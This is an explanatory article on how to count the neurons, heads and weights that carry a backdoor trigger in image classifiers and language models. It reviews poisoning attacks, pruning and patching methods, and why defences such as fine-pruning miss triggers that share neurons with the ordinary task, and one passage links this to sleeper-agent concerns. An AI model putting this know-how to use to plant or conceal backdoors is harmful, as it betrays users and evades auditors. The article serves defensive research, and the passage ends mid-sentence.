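# How Large Is the Circuit Behind a Backdoor Trigger? Counting the Neurons, Heads and Parameters of a Conditional Switch

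## Backdoor triggers and the parts of a network that can carry them

A backdoor is a rule that makes a neural network behave normally unless its input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger, such as a patch in the corner of an image or a set phrase in a text. The trigger switches the network to a second behaviour, usually one that an attacker chose in advance. On inputs without the trigger, the network performs its task about as well as one trained without a backdoor. Attackers plant backdoors by adding altered examples to the training data or by tampering with the training process. Researchers also plant them, because this gives them a conditional rule whose condition they know exactly.

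In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) put a backdoor in a road-sign detector by training it to label a stop sign as a speed-limit sign whenever the stop sign carried a yellow square the size of a Post-it note. The detector mislabeled 90.3% of the altered stop signs. Its average accuracy on unaltered signs was 89.3%, against 90.0% for a detector trained without the backdoor. In the simplest kind of image backdoor, which *WaNet* (2021) calls "all-to-one", a fixed patch sends every picture to the same class. In *Fine-Pruning*, Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2018) reproduced an example from face recognition in which the patch is a particular pair of sunglasses. Their network identified everyone wearing the sunglasses as one target person and still had 97.8% accuracy on faces without them.

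An attacker free to redesign the network could build a backdoor from separate parts: one network for the ordinary job, a second that looks only for the trigger, and a final layer that chooses between their answers. Gu and colleagues describe this design but rule it out because the customer normally specifies the architecture and would notice the extra parts. The trigger detector therefore has to fit inside a network of fixed shape, among weights that also do the ordinary job, which raises the question of how much of the network it takes up.

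Early attacks on language models used a single odd word or string, such as "cf", as the trigger, according to *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025). *Gaperon* (2025) describes a more recent, deliberately harmless trigger that developers planted in a family of French and English language models. After three Latin words, the models continue an English text in French. The 8-billion-parameter model switched language on 98.9% of test documents, and the 1.5-billion-parameter model did so on 91.2%.

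Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, planted a trigger that makes a model produce gibberish. They found that 250 poisoned documents were enough for every model they trained, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, although the largest saw more than twenty times as much clean text as the smallest. This number measures how much poisoned data it takes to install a backdoor. It would fit well with a backdoor whose size does not grow with the network, but it does not measure how much of the network the backdoor uses.

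### Attack success rate and clean accuracy

Two scores describe a backdoored network. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered inputs on which the network shows the second behaviour. Clean accuracy is its performance on inputs without the trigger. For a language-switching backdoor, Souly and colleagues define ASR as the percentage of triggered texts in which the model changes language, and clean accuracy as the percentage of untriggered texts in which it does not.

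Either score alone can mislead. A face recogniser that gave the target's name for every photograph would have an ASR of 100% and be useless. A backdoored network can have the same clean accuracy as a network without a backdoor. Gu and colleagues' backdoored handwritten-digit classifier had an error rate of 0.48% on clean images, slightly better than the 0.50% of the version without a backdoor, and it gave the attacker's chosen answer on 99.44% of triggered images. A customer with only clean test images would have had no reason to reject it. The scores also trade off. In *TrojanZoo* (Pang, Zhang and colleagues, 2020), a benchmark of backdoor attacks and defences, attackers could often raise ASR a lot with a small loss of clean accuracy.

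Both scores are also needed when someone tries to find the backdoor by removing parts of the network. Deleting the whole network brings the ASR to zero, so a removal is informative only if the network keeps its clean accuracy. In *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026) encountered this problem with the 8-billion-parameter Gaperon model. Corrupting its internal state at the last position of the prompt, at any layer, stopped the French trigger completely but also damaged the model's general abilities, because that position carries much more than the trigger.

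Published success rates are not always computed the same way. The 100% for the sunglasses is the share of triggered faces that the network assigned to the target. For a road-sign backdoor with no particular target, Liu and colleagues instead computed one minus the ratio of triggered accuracy to clean accuracy, which gave 99.2%.

Souly and colleagues also measure near-trigger accuracy, which is how often the model behaves normally when the input contains something similar to the trigger but not the trigger itself. This matters for counting because the network may have learned a broader rule than the one its makers planted. Kulumba and colleagues tried the three Latin words in all six orders. Five orders, including the original, worked at least 96% of the time, while the full reversal worked 69.8% of the time. The model had learned something close to "these three words, in almost any order",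 so any count of the parts behind the backdoor applies to that looser rule.

### Why the size matters

Many different rules fit the same training data, and training tends to favour the simple ones. Louis, in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, argues that networks are exponentially biased at initialisation towards functions with a short description. This bias could help weed out rules of the form "do A, except when C, then do B", since plain "do A" is simpler, but how much it helps depends on how much complexity the exception adds. If the exception takes up a large part of the network, the bias should count heavily against it. If it needs only a small part, the two rules are almost equally simple and the bias gives little protection, least of all when C never occurs in training and no example counts against the exception. The added complexity also depends on what the network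 already knows. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) measures complexity "given a good world model", so that only the additional description length matters. It argues that a bias towards simplicity can even favour a deceptive model if a simple goal of the model's own takes fewer bits to specify than the intended one, though it expects no such advantage where the intended goal is itself simple, as in plain next-word prediction. *You Are What You Eat* (2025) raises a related concern about shortcuts that are simpler than the intended behaviour and less well aligned. Measuring how much complexity one "except when" adds is therefore useful for anyone worried about sleeper agents, models that behave well until some condition is met.

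### The parts that can be counted

The smallest unit is the weight, a single number that training adjusts. A neuron multiplies each output of the previous layer by a weight, adds the results and a constant called the bias, and applies a simple non-linear function to the sum. For a whole layer, a = φ(w·a′ + b), where a′ is the previous layer's outputs, w the weights, b the biases and φ the non-linear function. A common choice of φ returns zero for any negative sum, so a neuron can output zero on every ordinary input. Such dormant neurons are an obvious place to look for a backdoor.

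Image classifiers are usually convolutional networks, which slide small grids of weights, called filters, across the picture. All the neurons that share one filter form a channel. The digit classifier of Gu and colleagues shows how much the choice of unit matters. Its second convolutional layer has 32 channels, each with 64 neurons that share a filter of 400 weights. Deleting one channel can therefore be counted as removing one channel, 64 neurons or 400 weights. It also leaves 8,192 of the network's about 280,000 weights, all in the next layer, without input. The terminology adds to the confusion, because Liu and colleagues write of "pruning a neuron" when they mean removing a whole channel.

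Language models are built differently. Nearly all are transformers, which split a text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keep a long list of numbers for each token position. This list is the residual stream. As Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe it, the stream at any point is simply the sum of the token's initial representation and the outputs of all the layers so far. Two kinds of part read from it and add to it:

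- An attention head moves information from one token position to another. Each layer has many heads working in parallel.
- An MLP (multi-layer perceptron) is a block of ordinary neurons. It handles each position separately, so it can transform information but cannot move it along the text.

Every part adds its output to the same stream, so a researcher can remove one part's output without changing the others, at least until later layers react. *Weight Patching* (2026) therefore treats attention heads and single MLP neurons as its basic units.

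The 8-billion-parameter Gaperon model has 32 layers of 32 heads, 1,024 in total, and a residual stream 4,096 numbers wide. Elhage and colleagues note that an MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. At that ratio, a model of this size would have around half a million MLP neurons. One per cent of such a model could mean ten heads, five thousand neurons or 80 million weights, and a backdoor that looks small by one of these counts may not look small by another.

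The residual stream needs separate treatment because it does no processing of its own. Its 4,096 coordinates are also arbitrary. As Elhage and colleagues point out, rotating the whole space and adjusting the matrices that read from and write to it would leave the model's behaviour unchanged. It makes more sense to count the independent directions that carry a signal, and to record at which layers and positions they carry it, than to count coordinates.

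Heads and neurons are more convenient units, but they are not natural ones either. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) reviews evidence that single neurons and single attention heads respond to several unrelated things, and that some representations may spread over several layers. A backdoor could therefore use a small part of what each of many neurons does. Counting those neurons would make the backdoor look large, even if its signal was a single direction.

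### Pruning, ablation and activation patching

Pruning permanently deletes parts of a network. To prune the face recogniser, a researcher deletes one layer's channels one at a time, tests the network after each deletion, and records how many are gone when the sunglasses no longer trigger the backdoor.

Ablation overwrites a part's output while the network runs, without changing the weights. To test an attention head in Gaperon, a researcher gives the model an English text ending in the trigger, replaces that head's output with zeros or with an average, and checks whether the model still continues in French.

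The replacement value affects the result. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, consider averages slightly more principled than zeros, because zero has no special meaning inside a network. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) explains that an average erases only the information that varies across the prompts used to compute it and keeps whatever they share, such as generic grammar processing. If all of those prompts contain the backdoor trigger, the average can preserve the signal that the researcher wants to remove.

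Activation patching copies a part's output from one run into another. A researcher runs the model on a text with the trigger and saves one head's output, runs it again with the trigger spoiled, pastes the saved output into the second run, and measures how far the prediction moves back towards French. Kulumba and colleagues express the movement as a percentage:

Recovery = (patched − spoiled) ÷ (triggered − spoiled) × 100

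Each term is the model's average score for a set of French tokens minus its average score for a set of English ones. A recovery of 0% means that the pasted output changed nothing, and 100% means that it restored the trigger's full effect. (Kulumba and colleagues call the triggered run the "clean" one, a habit of the patching literature and the opposite of what "clean" means in research on backdoors.)

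Patching results depend on how the two runs differ. Heimersheim and Nanda use the prompts "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in", which share their language and grammar, so patching between them picks out the parts of the network that deal with the landmark. For a trigger, a similar control is a text with the same tokens in a scrambled order, which Kulumba and colleagues use. Without it, a head that merely responds to Latin could be mistaken for part of the backdoor.

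Pasting a part's output from the triggered run into the spoiled run tests whether that part is enough to bring the behaviour back. Copying from the spoiled run into the triggered one tests whether the behaviour depends on that part. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that neither result implies the other. If two heads can each pass on the trigger signal, either one may be enough while neither is necessary, so the number of heads counted as part of the backdoor depends on which test the researcher ran.

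## Deciding what "smallest circuit" means before counting

"The backdoor uses three neurons" can mean that deleting three neurons disables the trigger, that three neurons are enough to keep it working, or that someone could install it by rewriting three neurons in a clean network. There are therefore three counts to keep apart:

- The removal set is the smallest set of parts whose loss stops the trigger from working.
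- The sufficient set is the smallest set of parts that still carries the trigger when a researcher removes all the other candidates.
- The smallest edit is the fewest weight changes that turn a clean network into a backdoored one.

Someone who wants to disable a backdoor needs to know the removal set. The size of the smallest edit comes closest to measuring how much complexity an exception adds to a rule. A network of a few neurons is enough to show how much the counts can differ.

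### One behaviour, four networks

Suppose that a trigger has two features, a and b, each equal to 1 when present and 0 when absent. A detector neuron computes

h = ReLU(a + b − 1)

where ReLU leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. The detector outputs 1 when both features are present and 0 otherwise. On every input the correct class leads the attacker's target class by 3 points, so the target wins only if its score gains more than 3. Each detector adds its output, multiplied by a weight, to the target's score. Here are four ways to build the backdoor:

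| Detectors | Gain when the trigger is present | Sufficient set | Removal set |
|---|---|---|---|
| One, weight 10 | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| Three, weight 10 each | 30 | 1 | 3 |
| Three, weight 2 each | 6 | 2 | 2 |
| Three, weight 1.2 each | 3.6 | 3 | 1 |

All four networks give the same answer to every input. With three detectors of weight 10, any one is enough to activate the backdoor, so a defender has to delete all three. With weight 2, two detectors add 4 points and one adds 2, so the trigger still works after one deletion but not after two. With weight 1.2, two detectors add only 2.4 points, so deleting any one of the three disables the trigger.

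In general, if there are n identical copies and the target needs m of them, the sufficient set has m members and the removal set has n − m + 1. Deleting n − m copies leaves m, which is still enough, and deleting one more leaves too few. The two sizes add up to n + 1, so for a given number of copies, a smaller sufficient set means a larger removal set.

Reliability engineers call this arrangement a k-out-of-n system, which works as long as at least k of its n components work. *Quantifying Dependence Effects on k-out-of-n Reliability Relative to the Independent Benchmark* (Torrado, 2026) gives the lifetime of such a system as the (n − k + 1)th shortest of its components' lifetimes, which is the same relation. Engineers call the sufficient sets path sets and the removal sets cut sets.

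The formula holds only for interchangeable copies. Rausand's *Structure Analysis* gives the example of a "bridge" of five components, in which the fifth component joins two parallel two-component routes in the middle. Its smallest path set and smallest cut set each have two members, so their sizes add up to 4, while the formula would give 6.

Even in such cases, a removal set must include at least one member of every sufficient set, or an intact sufficient set would survive the removal. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) prove in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* that the smallest set overlapping every sufficient set is the smallest removal set, and that the smallest set overlapping every removal set is the smallest sufficient set. The proof assumes that adding parts to a sufficient set never makes it insufficient. With three detectors of weight 2, the sufficient pairs are {1, 2}, {1, 3} and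 {2, 3}. No single detector belongs to all three pairs, but any two detectors overlap every pair, so the smallest removal set has two members.

### The smallest edit depends on the clean network

The removal set and the sufficient set describe the network that training happened to produce. The smallest edit is the least that must change in a given starting network to get the same behaviour, so it is the same for all four networks above if they share a clean original.

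Suppose the clean original has several spare neurons, with all their weights and biases at zero, and the two features can reach the target class only through them. Adding one detector changes four numbers (two incoming weights, the bias and the output weight), and adding three detectors changes twelve. But the smallest edit changes only three. With incoming weights of 1, an output weight of 2 and the bias left at zero, one feature adds 2 points and both together add 4, and only 4 is enough to change the answer. This edit relies on the correct class leading by 3 points everywhere. On real data, where some leads are narrower, it would reduce clean accuracy somewhat.

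If the clean network already has a neuron that responds to a and b together for some ordinary purpose, the edit only has to change one output weight. Counting neurons in the finished network would not reveal how small the edit was, because the count includes one detector whether the edit added it or the clean network already had it.

Some work measures an edit by its size rather than by the number of weights it changes. For simple architectures, *Theory of Minimal Weight Perturbations in Deep Networks* (2026) derives exact formulas for the smallest weight change that moves a given input across a classifier's decision boundary. The two measures can favour different edits. Suppose a clean network already has three neurons that each detect both features. Raising one output weight from zero to just over 3 changes one weight, and the change has a Euclidean length of about 3. Raising all three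 output weights from zero to just over 1 changes three weights, but the length is only about 1.7 (the square root of 3).

### Why deleting one part at a time can miss the circuit

The easiest experiment is to delete each part in turn and list those whose deletion disables the backdoor. With three detectors of weight 10, the list is empty because any one of them is enough to trigger the backdoor. If each has weight 1.2 instead, the list contains all three, although a defender would need to delete only one.

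*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes the two cases as logic gates. The detectors of weight 10 form an OR gate, since any one of them can do the job alone, and the detectors of weight 1.2 form an AND gate, since all of them must be present. The smallest set of connections that keeps a behaviour includes every input to each AND gate but only one input to each OR gate. The smallest set whose removal destroys the behaviour is the reverse, with every input to each OR gate but only one to each AND gate. The paper also defines an ADDER gate, whose inputs add up and all belong to both sets. In the language models studied, OR gates typically linked backup paths for the same function. The detectors of weight 2 form neither an OR gate nor an AND gate, since they need two out of three to be present.

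Deleting parts in pairs catches some of what single deletions miss. Mahdavi, Zamanifar and colleagues (2026), in *ApproxBrain*, who looked for small sufficient circuits in simulations of the fly nervous system, use a score for each pair of neurons i and j:

γ = D(neither) + D(both) − D(i) − D(j)

Here D is the damage after deleting the neurons in brackets. If D is 1 when the trigger fails and 0 when it works, two detectors of weight 2 score 0 + 1 − 0 − 0 = 1, because the trigger survives losing either one but not both. Two detectors of weight 1.2 score 0 + 1 − 1 − 1 = −1, because deleting either one already breaks the trigger. Two detectors of weight 10 score 0, the same as two neurons unrelated to the trigger. Only deleting all three detectors reveals their role, and Mahdavi and colleagues warn that tests on pairs can miss interactions that appear only among three neurons.

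A backup does not have to be active before the deletion. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found that ablating one attention layer of a language model caused another layer to change its output to compensate. Heimersheim and Nanda put the compensation at about 70% of the lost effect. At that rate, a part that normally contributes 10 points would appear to contribute 3, and could fall below a researcher's cut-off for inclusion.

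Which parts a "minimal" circuit includes depends on what "minimal" means. Hadad and colleagues distinguish four meanings with a toy network that combines six parts with exclusive-or (the output is 1 when an odd number of the parts are 1). The first part is x₂, the second and third are both x₁, the fourth and fifth are both "x₁ exclusive-or x₂", and the sixth is always zero, so the output is always x₂.

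- A quasi-minimal circuit has at least one part that it cannot lose. The first five parts qualify.
- A locally minimal circuit cannot lose any single part. The first three qualify, even though deleting the second and third together does no harm, because they cancel each other out.
- A subset-minimal circuit cannot lose any group of parts. The second and fourth qualify.
- A cardinally minimal circuit is the smallest of all, which here is the first part alone.

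So a "minimal" circuit for this one function can have five, three, two or one parts. The often-used criterion in *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) differs from these because it keeps any part that would matter if some set of other parts were deleted. Two complete parallel circuits both pass, and so would all three detectors of weight 10, although one is enough.

Only cardinal minimality matches the definitions of the removal set and the sufficient set used here. Published counts seldom reach it because there is almost certainly no efficient general method for finding minimum sets, as Sharma (2020) showed in *The PSPACE-hardness of understanding neural circuits*. A count from a practical search is therefore an upper limit on the minimum size. In the fly simulations of Mahdavi and colleagues, one search method got down to 148 neurons in five of seven attempts, while another stopped at 221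 on the same circuit.

### Choices that change the number

The size of a circuit can depend as much on which components are candidates for deletion as on the unit being deleted. If the three detectors of weight 10 sit in one layer, deleting whole layers reduces the removal set from three to one. The set also falls to one if the features themselves are candidates, because deleting feature a silences every detector. In the fly circuit, the search had to keep 145 input and output neurons, so it selected only three of the 148. Both 148 and 3 are correct sizes for that circuit.

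For language models, the most common units are attention heads and whole MLP blocks, according to *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust*. *LLM Forensics* (2026) instead studies the Gaperon triggers with sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that rewrite a model's internal state as a combination of a few active "features" from a large dictionary. No fixed ratio converts a count of features into a count of heads. A circuit's size can also be set in advance instead of measured. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (2026) selects the ten most important heads in each model, a cut-off based on earlier results that may not suit every model size, so ten is not an estimate of how many heads the trigger needs.

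**The replacement value.** The detectors output zero on clean inputs, so replacing them with zero restores their normal state. Replacing them with an average can leave them partly on. If half of the inputs behind the average contain the trigger, each detector's average is 0.5. With three detectors of weight 2, replacing two of them then leaves a gain of 2 + 1 + 1 = 4, and the trigger still works. One detector is now sufficient, and removing the backdoor requires replacing all three, so the pair of counts changes from (2, 2) to (1, 3) even though the network is the same. Replacing the single detector of weight 10 with its average adds 5 points to every input, which leaves the backdoor permanently on instead of removing it.

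*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* gives a similar case in a tiny transformer with a known program. One connection carries only the positions of the tokens, which do not vary between inputs. It counts as part of the circuit if its signal is replaced with zeros, which destroys that information, but not if its signal is replaced with one from another input, which leaves the information intact. Three automatic search methods had seemed to make mistakes on this network, but they recovered the circuit perfectly once the correct circuit was defined with the same kind of replacement that the search used.

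The choice of replacement value does not always change circuit size much. In small image classifiers, Hadad and colleagues found circuits averaging 20.0 neurons with zeros and 19.2 with averages for handwritten digits, and 65.1 and 64.1 filters for everyday objects. But circuits found by the two methods can be similar in size and still be fragile. Across the four datasets tested, only 33% to 63% of the circuits stayed faithful to the full network over a continuous range of replacement values.

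**The ASR threshold.** In the hand-built network, the trigger works on every input or on none. Suppose instead that the correct class leads by 3 points on half the inputs and by 5 on the other half. With three detectors of weight 2, the intact network has an ASR of 100%. Deleting one detector lowers the ASR to 50%, and deleting two lowers it to zero. If "working" means an ASR of at least 90%, the sufficient set has three detectors and the removal set has one. If it means at least 50%, both sets have two.

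The relation n − m + 1 holds in each case because both counts use the same threshold. In practice, a researcher might require an ASR above 90% to call a set sufficient and below 10% to call a backdoor removed. The counts are then three and two, which add up to 5 instead of n + 1 = 4. The results of the fly simulations also depend on the threshold. At a permitted loss of 0.05, only one circuit of 148 neurons passed, but at 0.10, alternatives of 148 or 149 neurons also passed.

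**A limit on lost clean accuracy** rules out deleting something that everything depends on, such as the last prompt position in Gaperon. In the hand-built network, it could also rule out deleting feature a if the ordinary task uses that feature too.

The same limit matters for sufficient sets, though less obviously. The single detector of weight 10 has four numbers, which can be counted separately. The incoming weight from a and the output weight are enough if the only test is success on triggered inputs. With just those two, the neuron adds 10 points whenever a is present, which includes every triggered input, but it also misfires on inputs that contain a without b. Preventing that takes all four numbers, so the two-number circuit has lost the condition that made the behaviour a backdoor. Restoring only the bias to the two-number circuit breaks it, since a alone no longer lifts the sum above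 zero. Adding a part to a working circuit can therefore stop it from working, and the overlap rule of Hadad and colleagues does not apply to this count.

A count can cover the part of a backdoor that recognises the trigger, the part that then produces the second behaviour, or both, and the two parts can differ greatly in size. In Gaperon, Kulumba and colleagues found that about ten heads in the early layers assemble the trigger and together account for 20–25% of the effect, while the MLP in the last layer turns the resulting signal into French and accounts for about 63%. These percentages overlap because restoring the last MLP's output also restores whatever the earlier parts had passed to it, so its 63% includes some of the heads' work.

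The last layer processes the trigger's signal much as it processes ordinary French. Counting only the trigger detector gives a few heads, while also counting the components that produce the second behaviour adds a whole MLP that the model needs anyway. The size of an added exception should include only what the host network did not already have. If the model could not otherwise produce the second behaviour, the components that produce it would count too.

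### What a reported circuit size must state

- Which count it is: removal set, sufficient set or smallest edit. For an edit, also the clean network it starts from and whether the figure is a number of weights or the size of the change.
- The unit, the number of candidates, and any parts that the search could not remove.
- Whether the figure is a proven minimum or the best that a search found, and how long the search ran.
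- What replaced the removed parts and, for an average, which inputs went into it.
- The ASR before and after, and the threshold for calling the trigger working or broken.
- The clean accuracy before and after, including on inputs that contain only part of the trigger.
- Whether the count covers the trigger detector, the second behaviour or both.

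## Counting by pruning neurons that clean inputs leave idle

Researchers first tried to locate backdoors by looking for dormant neurons. If the ordinary task leaves some neurons idle and the trigger activates them, pruning those neurons should disable the backdoor, and the number pruned should roughly indicate the backdoor's size. The idea dates from 2017 and 2018, when networks were small by today's standards, so the original results are mainly of historical interest. Researchers still routinely test new backdoors this way, but the numbers the method produces are easy to misread.

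### Neurons that respond only to the trigger

Gu and colleagues examined two of their backdoored networks. In the digit classifier, the trigger was a bright pixel, or a small pattern of bright pixels, in the corner of the image. Some of the 16 filters in the first layer appeared to respond specifically to it. The road-sign detector had no such filters in its first layer. Gu and colleagues suspect this is partly because the signs, and the stickers on them, appear at many sizes and angles. The network may therefore build its trigger detector over several layers, as it does for other complex shapes.

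Dedicated neurons did appear in the sign detector's last convolutional layer, which has 256 channels. Gu and colleagues averaged the layer's activations over clean images and over images with the sticker, and plotted the difference. Three distinct groups of neurons were active only when the sticker was present, and the sticker did not affect the layer's other neurons.

A plot of averages shows which neurons respond to the trigger, but not whether the backdoor depends on them. Gu and colleagues came closer to testing that when they kept the convolutional layers and retrained the final layers on clean images of Swedish road signs. The same neurons fired for the sticker, and accuracy was 74.9% on clean signs and 61.6% on signs with the sticker. When they multiplied these neurons' input weights by 100, accuracy with the sticker fell to 30.8%, so the neurons carry at least part of the trigger's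 effect. Accuracy on clean signs also fell, to 59.4%, which suggests that the amplified neurons were somewhat active without the trigger. The experiment does not give a count, because amplifying the neurons as a group does not show how many of them are needed for the backdoor to work.

Liu and colleagues took the observation as evidence of "spare learning capacity". On this reading, the ordinary task does not need every neuron, and the backdoor takes over some of the unused ones. Every successful backdoor confirms that the network has room for one without losing accuracy on clean inputs. But a high ASR cannot establish that the backdoor has neurons to itself, and the number of idle neurons that the trigger activates measures the backdoor's size only if it does.

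### How the pruning defence works

Liu and colleagues turned the idea into a defence and tested it on three backdoored networks: the face recogniser with the sunglasses trigger, a road-sign detector triggered by a Post-it note, and a spoken-digit recogniser triggered by a noise pattern. The noise made the speech network label each digit as the next one up. This backdoor was the least reliable of the three, with an attack success rate of 77%.

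The defence has four steps:

1. Run clean inputs through the network and record the average activation of each neuron.
2. Delete the neuron with the lowest average.
3. Measure clean accuracy again.
4. Continue up the ranking until clean accuracy has fallen by a set amount, which was 4% in these tests.

A researcher who planted the backdoor knows the trigger and can measure the ASR after every deletion, which a defender without the trigger cannot do. With the two curves together, the researcher can use the defence to count the neurons behind the backdoor.

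Liu and colleagues pruned channels, which they call neurons, only in the last convolutional layer of each network. They chose that layer because later layers represent features more sparsely, so each deletion there has a larger effect on the network's behaviour. This leaves out anything the backdoor uses in other layers. If the sign detector does use several layers to detect the trigger, pruning the last one counts only the channels that carry the final result.

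Liu and colleagues describe three rough phases:

- The lowest-ranked neurons respond to neither clean nor triggered inputs, and deleting them changes nothing.
- Pruning then reaches neurons that respond to the trigger but not to clean inputs. The ASR falls while clean accuracy stays about the same.
- Finally, pruning reaches neurons that the ordinary task uses, and clean accuracy falls.

Ranking neurons by their average activation on clean inputs does not guarantee that neurons that never respond to anything come before neurons that respond only to the trigger. Both have an average of zero, so the ranking should mix them together. If the trigger's neurons reliably come later, they presumably respond slightly to clean inputs, which would fit the loss of clean accuracy that Gu and colleagues saw when they amplified such neurons.

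By the time clean accuracy had fallen by 4%, the ASR had dropped from 99% to 0% for faces, from 77% to 13% for speech and from 98% to 35% for road signs. The road-sign figure overstates the backdoor's remaining effect. That backdoor has no particular target, so any mistake on a sign with a sticker counts as a success for the attacker, even if the backdoor didn't cause it. Gu and colleagues also tested a detector trained without a backdoor, and its accuracy was 90.0% on clean signs and 82.0% on signs with the sticker. That detector would have an ASR of 1 − 82.0/90.0, or about 9%, by the formula that Liu and colleagues use for road signs. An ASR of 35% is well above that, so pruning weakened this backdoor without removing it.

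### Why a collapse at 68% to 82% is not the size of the backdoor

In all three networks, the ASR dropped sharply once pruning had removed between 68% and 82% of the layer's neurons. Most of the deleted neurons did nothing for the trigger or for the ordinary task, so these percentages overstate the size of the backdoor. Pruning removed those neurons early only because they ranked lowest. Many would probably have been idle in a network without a backdoor too. Engineers who pruned ordinary networks to save computation had already found that they could delete a large share of the neurons without losing accuracy.

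The speech and road-sign networks both have 256 channels in the pruned layer, each with a filter of 3,456 weights. In a layer of this size, 68% is about 174 channels and 82% is about 210. The backdoor would therefore seem to need between 600,000 and 730,000 weights in one layer to respond to a noise pattern or a Post-it note.

The curve gives an upper limit on the size of the sufficient set. If the ASR is still high after 174 deletions, the 82 remaining channels are enough to carry the trigger through that layer. If it is still high after 209 deletions, 47 channels are enough. These channels are also used for the ordinary task, and the trigger may need only a few of them.

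The removal set is harder to read off the curve. It has to be inferred from where the ASR falls, between the last point at which the trigger still works and the first at which it fails. Suppose the trigger works after 174 deletions and fails after 184. Deleting the ten channels in between caused the failure in a network that had already lost 174 others, so those ten are a removal set for that pruned network but may not be one for the intact network. For the intact network, the curve shows only that deleting all 184 channels disables the trigger.

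The hand-built detectors from the previous section show how far apart the two can be. Suppose the layer contains three of them, at positions 176, 180 and 184 in the pruning order, and the other channels up to position 184 are idle. As before, the target class needs to gain more than 3 points.

| Detectors | Deletions before the trigger fails | Width of the fall | Smallest removal set |
|---|---|---|---|
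| Three, weight 10 each | 184 | 1 channel | 3 |
| Three, weight 2 each | 180 | 1 channel | 2 |
| Three, weight 1.2 each | 176 | 1 channel | 1 |

In each case a single deletion takes the ASR from 100% to zero, although the smallest removal set ranges from one channel to three. With detectors of weight 10, deleting only the 184th channel from the intact network would leave the trigger working, because either of the other two is enough. The curve would have looked the same if those two had been at positions 20 and 95.

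The fall can also be too wide. If the correct class's lead varies between inputs, as in the earlier ASR threshold example, the trigger with three detectors of weight 2 fails in two steps, at the 176th and 180th channels. The fall then covers five channels, three of which have nothing to do with the trigger.

A researcher can get a better count by starting from the intact network and deleting only the channels in the falling stretch. If the trigger still works, the earlier deletions had removed backups, and the count has to include some of them. If the trigger fails, the researcher can restore the channels one at a time and delete a channel again only if restoring it revives the trigger. Restoring any one of the channels still missing at the end would revive the trigger. This removal set may not be the smallest possible, but it leaves out channels that were deleted only because they came next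 in the ranking.

The number of neurons pruned by the time the defence stops is no better as a count of the backdoor's neurons. A defender who prunes until clean accuracy has fallen by 4% first deletes many neurons that neither the backdoor nor the ordinary task needs, then deletes some that the ordinary task does need.

### When the trigger and the ordinary task use the same neurons

Liu and colleagues also built versions of the three networks in which clean and triggered inputs activated the same neurons. Both kinds of input activated the same 3% of neurons in the last convolutional layer of the road-sign network, and the same 15% in the speech network. In the face network, about 84% of the neurons were dormant on both kinds of input, leaving about 16% to process clean and triggered inputs. The road-sign and speech networks have 256 channels each, so their shares come to about 8 and 38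 channels.

For faces and speech, the new versions worked almost as well as the old ones, with ASR and clean accuracy within about one percentage point of their earlier values. The road-sign version lost more, as its ASR fell from 99.1% to 89.9% and its clean accuracy from 84.9% to 82.0%. The layer needs eight channels to both classify clean inputs and respond to the trigger, so eight is only an upper limit on the number the trigger uses.

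A neuron can do both jobs in more than one way. Liu and colleagues suggest that a trigger could suppress neurons that are normally active, or that the network could encode the trigger in how strongly a neuron fires. In the hand-built network, one neuron might add 2 points to the target class on clean inputs and 6 points when the trigger is present. Because the correct class leads by 3, the neuron would change the prediction only when the trigger is present. This neuron is enough for a working backdoor but is never dormant, and its average activation on clean inputs would look like any other working neuron's.

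Pruning by clean activation fails on these networks:

- For faces, clean accuracy was already below 23% by the time the ASR fell.
- For speech, reducing the ASR to 13% cost 55% of clean accuracy, compared with 4% in the earlier version.
- For road signs, the ASR stayed high even as clean accuracy fell.

Pruning in this order yields no removal set within any reasonable limit on lost accuracy, though a different ranking might. Adversarial neuron pruning, a later method, ranks neurons by how they react to disturbance instead of how active they are on clean inputs.

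The result also weakens the spare-capacity explanation, since it shows that backdoors can use idle neurons but do not have to. The two road-sign networks have the same architecture and nearly the same pair of rules, yet the trigger has dedicated neurons in one and shares neurons in the other. The number of dedicated neurons therefore depends on how the network learned the rule, and cannot by itself measure how complicated the rule is.

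Pang and colleagues include a measure of this overlap in their benchmark. For the layer just before the output, they take the k most active neurons on clean inputs, N_c, and the k most active on triggered inputs, N_t, and compute

Neuron-separation ratio = 1 − |N_t ∩ N_c| ÷ |N_t ∪ N_c|

The ratio is 0 if the two sets are identical and 1 if they have no neurons in common. If k is 10 and the sets share eight neurons, they contain 12 distinct neurons in total, and the ratio is 1 − 8/12, or about 0.33. This is a quick way to check whether pruning idle neurons could work. It does not give the backdoor's size, because the researcher chooses k in advance. It also does not capture differences in how strongly the same neurons fire.

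### Why retraining on clean data helps after pruning

Liu and colleagues' full defence, called fine-pruning, adds a second stage. After pruning, the defender fine-tunes the network, training it a little more on clean data only.

Fine-tuning alone should have little effect on a backdoor in idle neurons. Training changes each weight in proportion to the gradient, which measures how much a small change in that weight would alter the network's error. For a neuron with output a = φ(z), where z = w·a′ + b, the gradient for its incoming weights is

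g × φ′(z) × a′

Here g is the effect of the neuron's output on the error, and φ′(z) is the slope of the non-linear function. With ReLU, the slope is zero whenever z is negative, so a neuron that stays dormant on every clean input has a gradient of zero for its incoming weights. The gradient for an outgoing weight is proportional to the neuron's output, so it is also zero. Retraining on clean data therefore leaves the trigger detector unchanged.

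Neurons that do both jobs are in a different position. Clean inputs activate them, so their weights change, and no clean example gives the network a reason to preserve its response to the trigger. Pruning should therefore deal with triggers in idle neurons, and fine-tuning with triggers in shared ones. Liu and colleagues measured the ASR of both versions of each network:

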